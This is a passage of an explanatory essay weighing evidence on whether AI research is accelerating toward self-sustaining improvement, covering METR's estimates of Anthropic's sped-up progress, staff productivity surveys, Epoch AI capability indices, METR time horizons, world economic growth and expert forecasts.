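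Much of the evidence comes from models that Anthropic has not released. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could still see a steady pace with a single jump, at Claude Mythos. The scores of the newest internal models make that reading much harder to defend. They also raised the estimate from 1.7, which Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model, to 1.9.

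METR's overall judgement has a wider range, from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, because it also takes into account uncertainties other than noise in the scores. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists several of these uncertainties. The index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may overstate the real improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow. If it was 20% below normal, the recent pace is only about 1.5 times normal.

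METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed roughly 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty. If the pace of progress has doubled, AI by itself has made progress about 1.8 times as fast. That is just under a doubling, so the November estimate is compatible with what Anthropic said in August. METR's Ajeya Cotra nevertheless thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy.

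### Why staff feel twelve times faster

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains than the index shows. In informal polls, users of its most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because respondents put little effort into them and speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

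The two figures could both be right if experiments hold research back. Suppose research depends equally on researchers and on computing power for experiments, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. Making the researchers 12 times as productive without adding any computing power would then raise research output by a factor of

1 / (½ + ½ · 1/12) = 1.85.

This does not show that the elasticity is 0.5, since the answers are probably inflated and Anthropic has been adding chips. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of such a survey in May, citing the small sample, the coarse questions and the company's framing of them. METR's earlier research had also found that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

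Counting code avoids relying on opinions, but it can mismeasure productivity. Anthropic calculated that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and warned that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that under standard economic assumptions the additional code still implies that coding agents more than doubled what a researcher achieves. In a simple model, output is proportional to code raised to the power of coding's share of the job. If that share is one third, eight times as much code gives twice the output. This assumes the new lines are as useful as the old ones, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

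### Faster is not yet self-sustaining

Anthropic's progress could have doubled in speed without being able to keep accelerating on its own. Cunningham and colleagues put the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration at about 15% more research for each point on the capability index. METR's estimate allows a rough comparison. If AI has made overall progress 1.8 times as fast, and half of the earlier progress came from larger training runs, which did not speed up, then the other half, which came from better algorithms, must have become 2.6 times as fast.

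Over the same period, Anthropic's models gained at least 16 points, measured from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.8. The speed-up averages about 6% per point over those 16 points, far below the threshold, but it would be 13% per point if all of it came in the last eight. The loop therefore seems too weak on average to reach the threshold, but it may have come close recently, and the data are too poor to rule out that it has crossed it.

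METR found no bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more data. It also heard that people still lead the research and use AI as an assistant, while fully autonomous work by AI plays a smaller part.

Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, another of Anthropic's co-founders, defended the cuts in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised that Anthropic would provide its own analysis.

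There is some reason for suspicion, because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and evidence of rapid progress could raise the share price. But METR depends on donations and accepts no payment from AI companies, although they do give it access to their models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, which makes it less likely that they saw what they hoped to see.

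Cunningham and colleagues have suggested figures that companies could publish without revealing their methods, such as how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people and computing, and what share of technical advances AI produces. These would be far better evidence about the feedback loop than the amount of code or the staff's impressions.

### Capability across the industry

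Anthropic is one company, so its acceleration does not necessarily mean that the best AI available anywhere is improving faster. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked at four measures of capability. For each, it fitted several curves, including a straight line and a hyperbola, and compared how well they predicted data left out of the fit. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four.

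Epoch attributes the change to reasoning models, which first appeared in 2024 and work through a problem at length before answering. In Epoch's later figures, the best score on its index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The best score was 142 in December 2024 (OpenAI's o1), 150 in August 2025 (GPT-5) and 167 in September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra). This looks more like a single change of pace followed by steady progress than a feedback loop that keeps accelerating.

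Anthropic's pace could have doubled while the industry's best score rose steadily if the company was catching up with its competitors, or if its strongest models were not yet public. Catching up would be much weaker evidence of an explosion than faster progress in unreleased models. That progress should appear in Epoch's index once companies release the models, so public scores over the next year will help distinguish the two explanations.

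Earlier in 2026, Benjamin Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was too early to tell. Claude Mythos might have marked a real acceleration, but it was a single data point, and an unusually large increase in training compute might explain it. METR's later data make that explanation less likely, at least for Anthropic's progress as a whole. Todd also looked at the price of computing power, which should rise if better algorithms increase the value of each chip faster than manufacturers can increase supply. He thought prices might be rising, but ordinary growth in demand for AI would also raise them.

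### Longer tasks, and a test running out of them

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, is another way to look for acceleration. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains how METR combined three collections of tasks to compare models from 2019 onwards. One contains 66 short software tasks that take a person between one and 30 seconds. Another contains research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours.

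In the original study, the time horizon doubled every seven months. METR's *Featured Research* describes generally similar rates in nine other benchmarks, in fields such as mathematics, robotics and self-driving. For models released since 2024, estimates of the doubling time are closer to four months. That is faster, but in an explosion the doubling time would keep falling.

METR's time-horizon test is no longer precise enough to show whether this is happening. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, METR's collection included 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. The confidence interval for its time horizon therefore ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress if each doubling takes four months. As the newsletter Understanding AI explains,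 METR can put upper and lower bounds on a model's ability only if some tasks are too hard for it, so the apparent acceleration of early 2026 might have been a statistical artefact.

The headline figure also doesn't show how unreliable models are on long tasks. METR first estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks of 4 hours and 49 minutes half of the time. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives only 27 minutes for a success rate of 80%. Research often involves many steps that must all work, so the shorter figure may be a better guide to what a system can do unsupervised.

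Narrow tests show much larger gains. Anthropic asks its models to make the training code of a small language model run as fast as possible. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* reports that the average speed-up rose from 2.9-fold in May 2025 to 52-fold in April 2026. A human researcher would need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. Over a similar period, Anthropic's overall progress roughly doubled in speed. The difference suggests that much of AI development is work unlike this test, or waiting for experiments.

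### Nothing unusual in world output

Slow economic growth is the clearest evidence that a singularity in Hanson's sense has not begun. The IMF expects the world economy to grow 3.1% in 2026, about a tenth of Davidson's threshold for explosive growth. If the world did enter a new era on the Collisons' date, economic growth has not yet sped up to match.

Even Clark's most extreme scenario would not meet the threshold. In his lecture he cited a model by Anthropic's economists in which US output rises from $30.77 trillion to about $44 trillion by 2030. That is an increase of 43% in four years, or 9.4% a year, and at that rate the economy would take nearly eight years to double. Growth of 30% a year would bring output to $88 trillion over the same period. If the $44 trillion includes inflation, real growth would be slower still. Such growth would be extraordinary for a rich country, but it is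 in line with the slower forecasts of economists who study AI and far slower than a two-week doubling.

Workers' gains from AI are also unlikely to have had much effect on national figures. METR surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, and the median self-reported increase in the value of their work due to AI was between 1.4-fold and twofold. METR doubts that the effect is this large. Even if the reported gains were accurate and applied to the whole software industry, which is about 2% of the US economy, total output would rise only once, by at most 0.8% to 2%. Spread over several years, such a gain would be hard to distinguish from ordinary changes in growth.

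World output is a poor early warning of a singularity. An industry that makes up 1% of the economy and doubles every year adds only one percentage point to growth in its first year. It would take about seven years to match the rest of the economy, so economists would have time to notice it. If it doubled every two weeks, it would take about 13 weeks. Statistical offices usually publish output figures quarterly, some weeks after the quarter ends, so the transition could be largely over before the figures clearly showed it.

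Ordinary growth today is strong evidence that a two-week doubling of the world economy has not begun on any noticeable scale, though it is only weak evidence about whether one is coming. It also cannot show whether an intelligence explosion has started inside AI companies, because their research is a tiny part of the world economy.

### What forecasters make of the evidence

In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, a manuscript dated 30 November 2025, El Louadi (2025) argued that there were still no cases of sustained, autonomous self-improvement sixty years after Good described an intelligence explosion. El Louadi wrote that gains in experiments had been modest and had levelled off after one or two rounds, and that human researchers had conceived every major new architecture.

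His claim about autonomy has held up fairly well, since people still direct the research at Anthropic. His evidence against acceleration was weak even then. One graph compares fast-takeoff predictions with a smooth line of "observed" progress, but he calculated that line from the growth of training compute and a fixed formula for its effect, so it could not bend upwards if AI improved the algorithms. Another graph shows research spending rising from $52 billion to $250 billion a year while the annual gain on a popular knowledge test fell from 16.1 points to 3.6. Scores on that test cannot exceed 100%, so the gains had to shrink as models approached the top.

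The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025, brought its forecast forward by five months and cited METR's November findings as its most important new evidence. According to The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026), the group expects a superhuman AI researcher by 2027. It gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Mowshowitz judges that a twofold speed-up in October 2026 is several months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. That supports the scenario's account of how research speeds up, but not its later stages, in which AI systems become far more capable than people.

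Clark's forecasts are more cautious than his announcement. In May 2026 he gave a 30% chance that by 2027 an AI system would train a more powerful successor without human involvement, and about 60% by the end of 2028. When he said five months later that the singularity was here, he is unlikely to have meant that AI research already ran without people. More than twenty researchers, including the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, gave a similar timeline in a September 2026 paper, writing that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI could automate research projects lasting months by mid-2028.

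A broader group of forecasters expects a much longer wait. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the median expert expected it in 2050. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, expected it in 2047.

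To meet the question's standard, AI must outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. AI could speed up its own development long before then, so the panel's dates don't contradict METR's finding. But if AI soon automated AI research completely and its self-improvement then accelerated, a wait of more than twenty years to meet the standard would be very hard to explain. The panel also answered before METR published its estimate, and the institute says that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.
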